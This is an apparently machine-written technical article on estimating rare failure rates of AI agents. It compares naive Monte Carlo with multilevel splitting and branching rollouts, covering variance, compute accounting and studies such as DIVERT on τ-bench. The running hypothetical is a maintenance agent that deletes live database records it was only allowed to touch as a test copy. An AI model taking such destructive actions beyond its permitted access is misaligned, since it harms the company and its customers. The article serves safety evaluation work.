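# Compute efficiency of branching rollouts compared with naive Monte Carlo in agent evaluation

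## Full runs, branching runs and how to compare their cost

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. At each step, the model reads the record so far and writes text that usually includes a tool call, which is a request to run a command, edit a file, query a database or send an email. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the record before the next step. In an evaluation, the tools act on a sandbox, an isolated machine or container that stands in for the systems the agent would touch in real use. A trajectory is one run of the agent on a task, from the first prompt to termination.

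The model picks its words partly at random, so two trajectories on the same task can differ, and an agent that behaved well in a thousand runs may do serious damage in the next one. An evaluator who wants to know how often this happens must estimate $p$, the probability that a trajectory ends in a particular failure. Even a very small $p$ matters once enough people use a system. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that people send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behavior with probability one in a million could occur thousands of times daily. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues similarly that if a billion people ran agents around the clock, even a one-in-a-billion failure would keep happening.

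Naive Monte Carlo estimates $p$ by running the agent from the start many times and reporting the fraction of runs that fail. An evaluator can instead save the state of a run that has got some way towards failure and start several continuations from there, called branching rollouts. Branching can use many times less compute for the same precision, but it can also use more, depending partly on what the evaluator counts as compute.

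The running example is an agent that does maintenance work for a company and should touch only a test copy of the customer database. The failure is deleting records from the live database. Suppose this happens in 1 trajectory in 10,000, and that a trajectory takes 40 steps. All figures for this example are illustrative calculations.

### Why naive Monte Carlo is expensive

Each trajectory is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability $p$. The fraction of failures among $N$ independent trajectories therefore has variance $p(1-p)/N$. That number is tiny when $p$ is tiny, which makes the estimate look better than it is, so the useful quantity is the relative variance, the variance divided by the square of the true value:

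$$\frac{p(1-p)/N}{p^2}=\frac{1-p}{pN}$$

Its square root is the relative standard error, the typical size of the error as a fraction of $p$. For a fixed $N$, this relative error grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, which is why *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) calls the naive estimator highly unreliable for rare events.

For the database agent, a relative standard error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, and solving for $N$ gives 999,900, or about a million trajectories. The relative standard error is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of failures, so reaching 10% requires about a hundred failures, and therefore about a million runs. An evaluator who stops at 10,000 runs expects one failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none, in which case the estimate is zero.

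A million runs of a real agent would take a lot of money and time. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports about 9,700 dollars of model fees, 1,044 agent-hours and 286 GPU-hours for nine methods on 222 tasks each, which is just under five dollars and about half an hour per run. At those rates, a million runs would cost nearly five million dollars, almost all of it spent on runs in which nothing went wrong. They would take some 520,000 agent-hours, or about sixty years if the evaluator ran them one after another. For comparison, *EarlyEval* (2026) treats a single pass over a benchmark as expensive when it costs more than 2,200 dollars.

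### Multilevel splitting

The database agent must connect to the live database before it can delete live records. Suppose 1 trajectory in 100 opens a connection, always at step 20, and 1 in 100 of those goes on to delete something. Each probability is easy to estimate separately, since an event with probability 1/100 happens about ten times in a thousand tries. Multiplying them gives the 1/10,000 probability of a deletion, which is hard to estimate directly.

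Opening the connection is a level: an intermediate condition on the way to failure. Multilevel splitting estimates a rare probability by branching runs each time they reach one of a sequence of levels. Number the levels 1 to $m$, with the failure itself as level $m$, and write $p_k$ for the probability that a run which has reached level $k-1$ also reaches level $k$ (for $k=1$, that a run from the start reaches level 1). Since no run can be at level $k$ without having passed the ones below,

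$$p = p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_m$$

The part of the procedure between one level and the next is a stage. In the form that L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe, it goes like this:

1. Start $N_0$ independent runs from the first prompt and let each go on until it reaches level 1 or ends. Save the complete state of every run at the moment it first reaches the level. If $R_1$ runs get there, $R_1/N_0$ estimates $p_1$.
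2. Start $N_1$ branching rollouts from the saved states, each with fresh randomness, and let them go on until they reach level 2 or end. If $R_2$ get there, $R_2/N_1$ estimates $p_2$.
3. Carry on in the same way up to level $m$, and multiply the fractions together.

If no run gets through one of the stages, the procedure stops and the estimate is zero. The evaluator has to keep that zero, because rerunning until the estimate is above zero and reporting only that result would make the estimates too high on average.

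The idea comes from nuclear physics. In 1951 Kahn and Harris described it for particles moving through matter. When a particle enters a more important region, it is split in two and each piece gets "one-half the weight of the original particle". Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano developed a variant called RESTART in 1991, and engineers used splitting to estimate losses in telecommunication networks. In *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999) then worked out when splitting is efficient. They treated the runs reaching each level as successive generations of a branching population and proved that, under fairly restrictive conditions, the right amount of splitting brings the method close to the best that any rare-event method can do. The number of runs explodes if there is too much splitting, and the advantage over naive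 simulation disappears if there is too little.

Researchers later applied splitting to neural networks. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used it to estimate how often random perturbations of an input make a network fail, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) builds an estimator for language models on the same algorithm. Both methods need a Markov chain to alter the copied inputs, because identical copies add no new information. Agents don't need this step, because two branches from one saved state diverge as the model samples different words.

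### Weights, and why the estimate is unbiased

Starting so many runs in dangerous places would inflate the estimated failure rate if every failure counted in full, so we weight the failures to correct for this. When a run splits into $c$ branches, each branch carries $1/c$ of its parent's weight. The estimate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of runs started from the first prompt. With two levels, each starting run produces on average $p_1 \times c \times p_2$ failures of weight $1/c$, so their average total weight is $p_1p_2=p$. The estimator is therefore unbiased for any $c$, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value.

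When the evaluator sets the number of runs in each stage directly, L'Ecuyer and colleagues prove the same result by induction. They assume that the product of the first $k-1$ fractions averages $p_1\cdots p_{k-1}$. Every run in stage $k$ starts from a state that the agent reached, and these states occur with the frequencies at which the agent produces them. Each run therefore reaches level $k$ with probability $p_k$, so the new fraction averages $p_k$ whatever the earlier counts were, and the product of the first $k$ fractions averages $p_1\cdots p_k$. The proof does not require the branches to be independent, so it holds even though branches from one saved state share a past. The shared past does affect the variance.

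The argument does assume that each branch continues as an ordinary run would from that point. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) branch conversations between a customer-service agent and a simulated user. At each branch point they generate three alternative replies from the user and continue with the one least like the original. On airline tasks with two full runs each, adding eight branches raised the number of failures found from 15.0 to 19.7 per 100,000 agent tokens. But the failure rate among those branches reflects deliberately unusual users, and no weight of the form $1/c$ converts it to $p$. Their saved states also include the original random seed, which an evaluator estimating $p$ has to replace at every branch because the branches may otherwise be identical.

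Prepared states raise a similar difficulty. In some dangerous-capability evaluations the evaluator sets up the situation at each milestone by hand and tests the agent from there. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyze what such tests can certify, and they need a separate assumption, which the tests themselves do not check: success rates from the prepared states must be at least as high as those from the states the agent would reach in deployment. Splitting does without the assumption because the agent's own runs supply the states. The evaluator pays for that, since those runs cost compute. (Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues leave the cost of reaching the milestone states out of their count.)

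Shortcuts past a level can also bias the estimate. If the database agent can wipe live records through a backup script without opening a connection, some runs will jump from below level 1 straight to failure. These runs count as having passed every level. An evaluator who records them as not reaching level 1 will underestimate $p$, with no sign of the error in the output.

### Fixed splitting factor or fixed effort

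The evaluator still has to decide how many branches to start. With a fixed splitting factor, every run that reaches the level gets the same number of continuations, say 100. The size of the next stage is then random, because it depends on how many runs arrive. With fixed effort, the evaluator sets the number of runs in each stage beforehand and divides them among the available saved states. The evaluator can draw the starting states at random or divide the runs as evenly as possible. L'Ecuyer and colleagues recommend the even division, which gives a smaller variance.

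A fixed factor is slightly better than fixed effort in theory if the evaluator knows the right factor, but in practice nobody does, because it depends on the probabilities that the evaluation is supposed to find. Suppose the evaluator of the database agent expects 10 runs in 1,000 to open the connection and sets the factor to 100. If 50 do, the second stage has 5,000 runs instead of the budgeted 1,000, and with more levels such errors multiply. If only 2 do, the second stage has 200 runs and will probably produce about two failures. Fixed effort keeps the stage at 1,000 runs in both cases, which is why L'Ecuyer and colleagues usually prefer it.

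Fixed effort needs more storage than a fixed factor. With a fixed factor, the evaluator can follow one starting run and all its descendants to the end before launching the next, so it never has to hold more than one saved state per level. Under fixed effort, the evaluator doesn't know how many branches each survivor gets until the whole stage has finished, so it has to keep all the saved states until then. A state may be just a few numbers in a queue simulation, but an agent's state can include the disk and memory of a whole machine.

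### The two-level example by hand

Take 1,000 runs of the database agent from the start, and suppose exactly the expected number, 10, open a connection to the live database. The evaluator saves those 10 states and starts 100 branches from each. Of the 1,000 branches, 10 delete live records. The estimate is

$$\frac{10}{1000}\times\frac{10}{1000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Adding up the weights gives the same answer. Each failed branch has a weight of 1/100, so the ten add up to 0.1, and dividing that by the 1,000 starting runs gives 1/10,000.

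We can estimate the precision by assuming for now that all states at level 1 are equally dangerous, so that a branch from any of them fails with probability 1/100. Each stage then contributes $(1-p_k)$ divided by its expected number of successes to the relative variance. Here that is 0.99/10 for each of the two stages, or 0.198 in total, which gives a relative standard error of about 44%. Fixed effort with 1,000 runs per stage gives 0.208 under an idealized formula from L'Ecuyer and colleagues, so choosing it instead would hardly change the precision here. An error of 44% isn't good, but 2,000 naive runs would most likely have produced no failures.

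The compute is less than that of 2,000 full runs because the branches start halfway. If a complete 40-step trajectory counts as 1 unit, a 20-step continuation counts as half a unit. In the first stage, 990 runs go to the end and 10 stop at step 20, which makes 995 units. The 1,000 branches add 500, for a total of 1,495 units.

### Variance times cost

The branching estimate has a relative variance of 0.198 and uses 1,495 units of compute. The standard measure for comparing it with naive Monte Carlo is the work-normalized variance, which accounts for both precision and compute by multiplying an estimate's variance by its expected compute. A lower value is better.

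The reason for multiplying, and not combining the two in some other way, is short. Let one independent repetition of a method have variance $\sigma^2$ and cost $w$ on average. A budget $C$ pays for about $C/w$ repetitions, and their mean has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{C/w}=\frac{\sigma^2 w}{C}$$

The budget is the same for both methods, so the one with the smaller $\sigma^2w$ gives the more precise answer. The principle goes back at least to Hammersley and Handscomb, who in 1964 measured the efficiency of a Monte Carlo method as inversely proportional to its variance times the work it took. The only difficulty is that the number of repetitions a budget covers is approximate, because repetitions vary in cost and the last one may be unfinished when the budget runs out. Glynn and Whitt (1992), in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators*, proved a limit theorem that supports the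 principle as the budget grows, but there is less reason to trust it when the budget is small. In fixed-effort splitting, a repetition is the entire multi-stage procedure, so a budget that covers only two runs of that procedure counts as small.

A noisier estimator can be more efficient if each sample takes less compute. Suppose estimator A has variance 4 per sample and uses 10 units of compute per sample, while B has variance 9 and uses 2. With 1,000 units, the evaluator gets 100 samples of A, whose mean has variance 0.04, or 500 samples of B, whose mean has variance 0.018. The variance with B is less than half that with A, which matches the products of variance and compute per sample, 40 for A and 18 for B. This comparison assumes that both estimators are unbiased. Averaging more samples doesn't reduce bias, and some popular shortcuts introduce it. L'Ecuyer and colleagues mention, for instance,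 abandoning runs that have fallen well below the level they reached.

The gain is the work-normalized variance of naive Monte Carlo divided by that of the branching method. A gain of 5 means that branching reaches the same precision for a fifth of the compute, and anything below 1 means that it wastes compute. Both methods estimate the same $p$, so relative variances will do in place of variances. For the database agent, with 1,495 units for each method:

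| | Naive Monte Carlo | Two-level branching |
|---|---|---|
| Runs from the start | 1,495 | 1,000 |
| Branches from level 1 | none | 1,000 |
| Expected failures seen | 0.15 | 10 |
| Relative variance | 6.69 | 0.198 |
| Relative standard error | 259% | 44% |

The gain is 6.69/0.198, or about 34. To reduce the relative standard error to 10%, branching would need about 19,800 starting runs and the same number of branches. Together these would use about 29,600 units of compute, compared with a million for naive Monte Carlo.

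The gain of 34 is a best case that assumes equally dangerous saved states, free saving and restoring, and the same compute per step late in a run as early on. Measured gains on language models can be far smaller. Liu and colleagues tested a close relative of splitting on a small story-writing model, where the rare event was a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. At fixed checkpoints, their method groups the half-written stories by some signal of progress and moves the sampling budget towards the rarer groups. They prove that the estimate is unbiased whatever the signal, but the gain depended heavily on which signal they used. Grouping at random gave a gain of 0.18, meaning that naive sampling would have needed less than a fifth as many samples. Grouping by a toxicity score on the partial text gave 0.38. The best signal, which used the model's internal activations early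 on and the toxicity score later, gave 2.16. These gains compare numbers of samples and leave out the extra work of computing the signal.

Some published comparisons at equal compute test branching as a way to solve tasks rather than to estimate failure rates. *Returning to Development States* (2026) gave a coding agent a million tokens per attempt at a task, to use either on fresh retries or on branches from a saved state. Retries solved 17 of 25 cases and branches solved 6. This is evidence against branching as a way to solve tasks, at least on the five tasks tested. It has no direct bearing on the variance of an estimated failure rate, because an agent trying to solve a task needs only one success, however improbable.

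### What to count as cost

So far we have measured compute in full runs. But a real evaluation uses several resources, and branching uses them in different proportions than naive Monte Carlo does.

Model inference has two phases. In prefill, the server processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first output token. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) explains that arithmetic limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode. A prompt token and an output token therefore take different amounts of accelerator time.

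The KV cache stores the attention keys and values that the model computes for each token it processes. As long as the server keeps this cache, the next step of the same session needs prefill only for the newly added tokens. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls this append prefill. The cache grows by one position for every token of prompt and output, and the server reads it again for each new token. Branches that share a prefix can in principle also share its cache, and a later section covers how much that saves.

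A snapshot is a saved copy of everything a run needs to continue, and a restore returns the environment to that saved state. Nakash and colleagues take a snapshot before every user turn, saving the conversation history, the agent's state, the tool environment's state, the simulated user's context and the random seed. Naive Monte Carlo starts each run from a clean copy of the initial sandbox, but branching requires copies from arbitrary points in the middle of a run, as *DeltaBox* (2026) notes for tree-shaped training methods.

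An evaluator comparing the two methods should keep a separate count of each of these:

- Tokens that the agent generates.
- Prompt tokens that the server processes afresh, and, in a separate column, prompt tokens that it reads from the cache.
- Accelerator time. This depends on the load as well as on the tokens, because servers decode many requests together in a batch.
- Sandbox time, meaning how long each machine or container stays up. It includes the time the sandbox sits idle while the model writes.
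- Snapshots and restores, or, where there is no snapshot, the replay of all earlier actions to rebuild the state.
- Calls to any model that scores progress or decides whether a run has reached a level. These can be cheap. In the work of Nakash and colleagues, choosing the branch points and writing the new user replies took between 0.08% and 0.2% of the total evaluation cost when the agent under test was a frontier model and the helper a much cheaper one. With a cheap agent the share would be higher.
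- Elapsed time from launch to answer. Here naive Monte Carlo has a built-in advantage, because all its runs can go at once, while a fixed-effort stage has to wait for the one before it. With unlimited machines the database agent's naive runs finish in the time of 40 steps and the two-stage procedure needs 60.

Every stage goes into these totals, along with all the runs that never reached a level.

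Most items on the list can be compared in money, but their prices differ widely. In the price list that *TraceBench* (2026) uses for four models, an output token costs four to six times as much as a fresh prompt token, and for three of the four a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one. Cached tokens can still account for most of the cost when there are enough of them. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) reports that agents writing computer-checked proofs of competition problems used 1.9 billion tokens, at an estimated cost of 1,760 dollars. Cache reads made up 95.4% of the tokens and 51.4% of the cost, while output made up 0.9% of the tokens and 23.1% of the cost. A simpler formula with one price for input and one for output, like the one in *AI Agent Systems* (2026), would count every re-reading of an old prefix at the full input price.

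*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari et al., 2026) compares three conventions for cached tokens, which count them at a tenth of the input rate, at zero or at the full rate. All three count output tokens the same as fresh input. A single model call late in a run, with 50,000 cached tokens, 2,000 new prompt tokens and 1,000 output tokens, would therefore come to 8,000, 3,000 or 53,000 units. Budanaz and colleagues found that the choice of weights decided whether a saving in their experiments was statistically significant, so they state their weights and publish all the raw token counts. This choice matters more for branching rollouts than for most workloads because they start with a long context already in place.

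Elapsed time can't be converted into tokens. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and copying sandboxes, took its snapshots while the agent's model was still producing a response. That wait was long enough to hide most of the overhead even of a much slower snapshot method, though the machines still did the extra work. The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), which compares several kinds of industrial maintenance task, work-order tasks handled by a single agent used 244,000 tokens on average and took 145 seconds. Tasks that needed several agents to cooperate used only 63,000 tokens but took 203 seconds. If two estimators had the same variance per run and these two profiles, the gain of the multi-agent one over the single-agent one would be 3.9 in tokens and 0.7 in seconds.

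## How many branches to run from one shared start

The two-level procedure for the database agent saves compute in two ways. It runs the first 20 steps once for many continuations, and it continues only the runs that have connected to the live database. A simpler design isolates the first saving. For every run, however harmless it looks so far, the evaluator runs the agent to a fixed step, saves the state and starts $R$ branches from it. The fraction of all branches that fail is an unbiased estimate of $p$, because each branch together with its prefix is an ordinary trajectory.

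### The variance and cost of a single fork

Write $S$ for the saved state at the fork and $q(S)$ for the probability that a branch from it fails. The average of $q(S)$ over all prefixes is $p$. The outcome of a single run (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) has variance $p(1-p)$, which is the sum of two parts:

$$V_b=\mathrm{Var}\big(q(S)\big),\qquad V_w=\mathbb{E}\big[q(S)\,(1-q(S))\big]$$

The between-prefix variance $V_b$ measures how much the saved states differ in danger. The within-prefix variance $V_w$ measures the randomness that remains after the fork. Averaging $R$ branches from one state divides $V_w$ by $R$ but doesn't reduce $V_b$, because every branch shares the same prefix, however unusual it is. The average therefore has variance $V_b+V_w/R$.

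If the prefix costs $c_p$ and each branch costs $c_s$, one prefix with its branches costs $c_p+R\,c_s$. The work-normalized variance is the product:

$$\left(V_b+\frac{V_w}{R}\right)(c_p+R\,c_s)=V_bc_p+V_wc_s+R\,V_bc_s+\frac{V_wc_p}{R}$$

Only the last two terms depend on $R$. One grows with $R$ and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$R=\sqrt{\frac{c_p\,V_w}{c_s\,V_b}}$$

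So an expensive prefix calls for more branches, and large differences between prefixes call for fewer.

When failures are rare, the share of the variance that lies between prefixes, $b=V_b/(V_b+V_w)$, is almost exactly the probability that a new branch fails, given that an earlier branch from the same saved state failed. The exact probability is $b+(1-b)p$, where $p$ is the overall failure rate. About 1 in 20 siblings of a failed branch also fail if $b$ is 5%, and about half do if $b$ is 50%. In the second case, the run was already at high risk of failing when it reached the fork.

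Suppose the evaluator forks the database agent at step 32 of 40 and every step uses the same amount of compute. A full trajectory uses 1 unit, so $c_p=0.8$ and $c_s=0.2$. The figures below are illustrative calculations, with the variance of a single run set to 1.

If 5% of the variance lies between prefixes, the best $R$ is $\sqrt{76}$, or about 9. The variance is then $0.05+0.95/9=0.156$ and the compute is $0.8+9\times0.2=2.6$, so their product is 0.404. A naive run has variance 1 and compute 1, so branching is about 2.5 times as efficient. If 50% of the variance lies between prefixes, the best $R$ is 2. The variance is then 0.75 and the compute is 1.2, so branching is only about 1.1 times as efficient.

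| Branches per prefix | Gain, no variance between prefixes | Gain, 5% between | Gain, 50% between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

If an evaluator assumes that 5% of the variance lies between prefixes and starts 9 branches from each, but the true share is 50%, branching needs 44% more compute than naive Monte Carlo for the same precision. This share is hard to know beforehand. A pilot of 1,000 full runs of the database agent would most likely contain no failures, so there would be no observed variance to split into between-prefix and within-prefix parts. Without better information, a small $R$ is safer. With these costs, two branches per prefix beat naive Monte Carlo as long as less than two thirds of the variance lies between prefixes.

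### Why the gain has a ceiling

In the table's second column, the gain approaches 5 but never reaches it. The variance $V_b+V_w/R$ is at least $(V_b+V_w)/R$, and the cost is more than $R\,c_s$, so their product is more than $(V_b+V_w)\,c_s$. The gain is therefore always below $1/c_s$. With $c_s=0.2$, it stays below 5 even if every prefix is equally dangerous, however many branches the evaluator runs from each.

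The gain also stays below $1/b$, because the variance never falls below $V_b$ and a prefix with its branches never takes less compute than one full run. If half the variance is between prefixes, the gain stays below 2 no matter how little compute the branches take.

Moving the fork usually raises one ceiling and lowers the other. With a later fork, each branch takes less compute, but more of the outcome has already been decided, so $b$ is larger. Forking improves efficiency only if $b$ is smaller than $c_p$, meaning that the prefix accounts for a larger share of the compute than of the uncertainty. This is the condition for the best $R$ to exceed 1, and the practical threshold is somewhat stricter because $R$ must be a whole number. Forking therefore suits an agent that spends 30 steps reading documentation before making one risky decision, but not one that makes its fatal mistake in the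 first few steps.

Gupta and Juneja (2026), in *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation*, work out the same trade-off for runs that fork many times. Their runs simulate stochastic differential equations, which describe quantities that change partly at random over time, such as asset prices. They divide a run into stretches. If stretch $k$ contributes variance $v_k$ and $n_k$ runs pass through it, the variance of the estimate is the sum of the $v_k/n_k$. When all stretches cost the same, the best $n_k$ is proportional to $\sqrt{v_k}$, subject to the constraint that $n_k$ can't decrease along the tree, because branches don't merge. If the $v_k$ are also equal, the best tree has no forks. The one-fork formula is the case of two stretches with unequal costs.

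Their experiments are a fair test of sharing without selection, because independent runs and branching runs had the same budget and were compared on the error of the final estimate. Branching lowered the mean error by 12–26% in many of the settings. Since the error of an average falls with the square root of the budget, independent runs would need roughly 1.3 to 1.8 times the budget to match that. Some fixed splitting factors did worse than independent runs. The best places to fork varied by model. They were near the midpoint for one small diffusion model, and along the whole run, but mostly near the end, for a model that generates faces. None of these systems is an agent, and the target was a whole distribution of outcomes, so the numbers are only a rough guide to the gain in an agent evaluation.

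### Evidence from training agents

Most measurements of branching in agents come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times and training makes the choices from the better attempts more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, runs each attempt independently from the prompt and compares its score with the group average. Tree-structured variants instead fork attempts partway through.

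He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, run one attempt to the end, fork it at the steps where the model was least certain, and compare sibling branches with each other. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, they varied the number of branches per fork, with about 13 scored attempts per prompt each time, and measured the variance of the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model:

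| Branches per fork | Gradient variance relative to GRPO | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 62.4% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 64.8% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 67.8% |
| 8 | 0.43 | 67.9% |
| 16 | 0.55 | 66.5% |

Variance was lowest at 8 branches. It was higher at 16, which He and colleagues attribute to the budget, which covered fewer than one fork per attempt on average at that setting.

This result applies to training and is not a recommendation of 8 branches for evaluations, even though the formula gave 9 in the first case above, because the two problems treat $V_b$ in opposite ways. Training requires comparing actions taken from the same state, so differences in how good the starting states were are noise, and comparing siblings removes them. He and colleagues prove that the variance of their training signal falls by an amount proportional to the between-prefix variance. An evaluator is estimating the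 average over prefixes, so it can't subtract that average out. He and colleagues also prove that forking later reduces the variance of their signal further, whereas in a failure-rate estimate it increases $V_b$. Their comparison also matches the number of scored attempts rather than the number of tokens. The headline saving of 38% is a count of policy updates: branching reached GRPO's final score after about 1,840 updates, where GRPO had used 3,000.

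*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does count tokens, in the same way as the one-fork formula. $K$ separate runs generate $K$ prefixes and $K$ continuations, but $K$ branches share one prefix, which saves $K-1$ prefixes. When an attempt reaches a state from which an earlier attempt succeeded, the method forks the current attempt and makes the new branch take the successful action. On simulated household tasks, it used 14.5–16.1% fewer tokens than GRPO and 32.5–39.4% fewer than Tree-GRPO, an earlier method that forks at random steps.

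These savings reflect both prefix sharing and faster learning, because Zhao and colleagues count tokens only until each model reaches its best validation score. The comparison between the two older methods is more useful to an evaluator, because it shows that prefix sharing alone did not guarantee a saving, even in training. Tree-GRPO, which shares prefixes, used 24–41% more tokens by its best validation score than GRPO, which does not. At the largest model size, its success rate was also no better (77.3%, against 77.6% for GRPO).

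Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) calculate in *R2-Searcher* that branching could theoretically produce about 1.5 times as many complete rollouts with the same compute. They assume that forks are spread evenly over the length of a run and that compute grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the average branch uses about half as much compute as a full run. One full run plus two branches then produces three rollouts with the compute of two full runs. More branches would raise the ratio, but never above 2, which is $1/c_s$ for a fork halfway through a run.

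A count of rollouts per token is not a gain, however, because sibling branches are correlated. In the one-fork design, $R$ branches carry as much information about $p$ as

$$\frac{R}{1+(R-1)\,b}$$

independent runs. With $c_s=0.2$, nine branches cost 2.6 units and nine separate runs cost 9, a saving of 71%. If $b$ is 5%, the nine branches are worth 6.4 independent runs. If $b$ is 50% they are worth 1.8, and the evaluator has paid 2.6 units for what naive Monte Carlo would deliver for 1.8. The saving in tokens is the same in both cases.

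The closest evidence on how large $b$ is for real agents comes from *TRACE* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They collected rollout trees from a model answering questions that need several searches, and many prefixes had a success rate near 0 or near 1. At such prefixes, siblings nearly always agree, so extra branches add little. Some of the extreme rates may be due to chance if each was estimated from only a few continuations. The rates are also for ordinary task success, and $b$ for a rare failure could be much smaller.

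Zou and colleagues also compared two ways to spend the same budget: 1,024 starting runs with 2 continuations each, and 512 starting runs with 6 each. With randomly placed forks, accuracy after training was nearly the same, at 49.5% for the first and 49.4% for the second. But the share of prompts with both successful and failed attempts was higher in the first, at 42.8% compared with 37.7%. Under the one-fork formula, more starts and fewer branches are also better when prefixes differ a lot.

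The position of the forks also matters. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) found that, in mathematical reasoning, trees reached at least one correct answer more often than parallel runs did for the same number of generated tokens. Evenly spaced forks did better than random ones. In another test at a fixed budget, forking at the most uncertain sentences solved 17.3% of problems, while forking at the most uncertain tokens solved 12.0%, because uncertain tokens cluster in a few places and the search kept resampling the same short passage. Here too, one correct answer was enough to count a problem as solved, so the results have little bearing on the error of an estimated rate.

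### DIVERT: branching to find failures

The closest published work to a branching agent evaluation is DIVERT, the IBM method by Nakash and colleagues that branches customer-service conversations. They tested it on τ-bench, a set of airline, retail and telecom tasks in which an agent must follow company policy while using tools and talking to a simulated customer.

DIVERT first runs some complete conversations. A language model then reads a finished conversation and picks the customer's turn where a different reply would most change the agent's behavior. The system restores the snapshot from just before that turn, inserts an altered reply and runs the conversation to its end. Later rounds can branch the new conversation again.

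Nakash and colleagues measured failures found per 100,000 tokens generated by the agent. With 12 trajectories per task, averaged over the three domains, they tested these versions:

| Design | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full runs | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full runs, 4 branches, ordinary customer replies | 15.1 | 75 |
| 8 full runs, 4 branches, altered replies | 15.8 | 80 |
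| 8 full runs, 4 branches, the most different of three altered replies | 16.2 | 81 |

More than half of the improvement came from branching with ordinary replies. But that version found failures in fewer tasks than full runs did, because four of its twelve trajectories repeat an opening the evaluator has already seen. Repeating openings also makes estimates less precise when results vary between prefixes.

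The size of the improvement depended on the agent. On the airline tasks, adding 4 branches to 8 full runs raised failures per 100,000 tokens from 14.7 to 16.4 for GPT-OSS-120B, from 12.8 to 13.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 97 to 125 for Llama 4 Maverick.

Full airline runs used 4,069 agent tokens on average, and branched runs used 3,273, or 19.6% fewer. In the one-fork formula, this makes $c_s$ about 0.80, so the gain from sharing is at most 1.24. DIVERT tends to fork early, so each branch has to generate most of the run again.

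Each branch also adds about 430 tokens of overhead, 103 for choosing the turn and 326 for writing three candidate replies. The simulated customer and the rest of the evaluation framework use 564 fewer tokens per branch, because they do not repeat the opening either. Nakash and colleagues put the net saving at 930 tokens per branch, or 16% of the 5,764 tokens that the agent and the customer generate in a full run. The overhead figures look too low, though, because they appear to leave out input tokens. The model that chooses the turn has to read the whole conversation, and its instructions alone are longer than 103 tokens. A full estimate of the overhead would include this input.

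Failures were also far from rare in these results. The published token totals imply that about 58% of GPT-OSS-120B's full airline runs failed. With two or four branches added to two full runs per task, about 60% of the full runs and branches combined failed. So the branches found more failures per token mostly because they were shorter, and only slightly because they failed more often.

### Why altered replies cannot give a failure rate

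The similar share of failures does not make DIVERT's branches a reliable estimate of $p$, because nothing in the method keeps the two rates close. In an example from Nakash and colleagues, a customer asks to cancel a booking but cannot prove that it is insured, and the agent correctly refuses. In the branch, the altered customer supplies an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancels the booking even though its own records show no insurance. Finding this failure is valuable, but to turn it into a failure rate, the evaluator would need to know how often customers supply such a number. If, for illustration, 1 in 50 ordinary simulated customers does so and half of the altered ones do, the altered branches overstate this failure 25-fold.

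Nakash and colleagues checked that the altered replies stay on task. A language model classified 25% of them as missing the purpose of the task, compared with 28% of the original replies. But a reply can be on task and still be very unusual, and a failure rate depends on how often each reply occurs.

Weighting each reply by its probability under the ordinary simulator divided by its probability under DIVERT could in principle correct for this. The probability under DIVERT is hard to get, because whether DIVERT keeps a reply depends on which other candidates it is compared with.

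The choice of fork causes a separate bias, which remains even with ordinary replies, because the model that picks the turn has read how the conversation ended. If it tends to pick the turn just before the mistake in failed conversations and an early turn in the rest, the branches start from dangerous states more often than the agent reaches them, and their failure rate overestimates $p$. To estimate $p$, an evaluator has to fix the fork in advance, as in the one-fork design, or choose it with a rule that uses only the run so far.

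### Sharing without selection in the database example

We can calculate all of these quantities for the database agent because the example gives each state's failure probability. Suppose every run forks at step 20, so that $c_p=c_s=0.5$. One state in 100 has an open connection to the live database and fails with probability 1/100, and the others never fail. This gives $V_b=9.9\times10^{-7}$ and $V_w=9.9\times10^{-5}$, so only 1% of the variance lies between prefixes and the best $R$ is 10. These conditions are excellent for sharing, but the gain is only 1.7, with a ceiling of 2. The two-level procedure forks at the same step and has a gain of about 34.

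To reach a relative standard error of 10%, forking every run takes about 599,000 units of compute, about twenty times as much as the two-level procedure.

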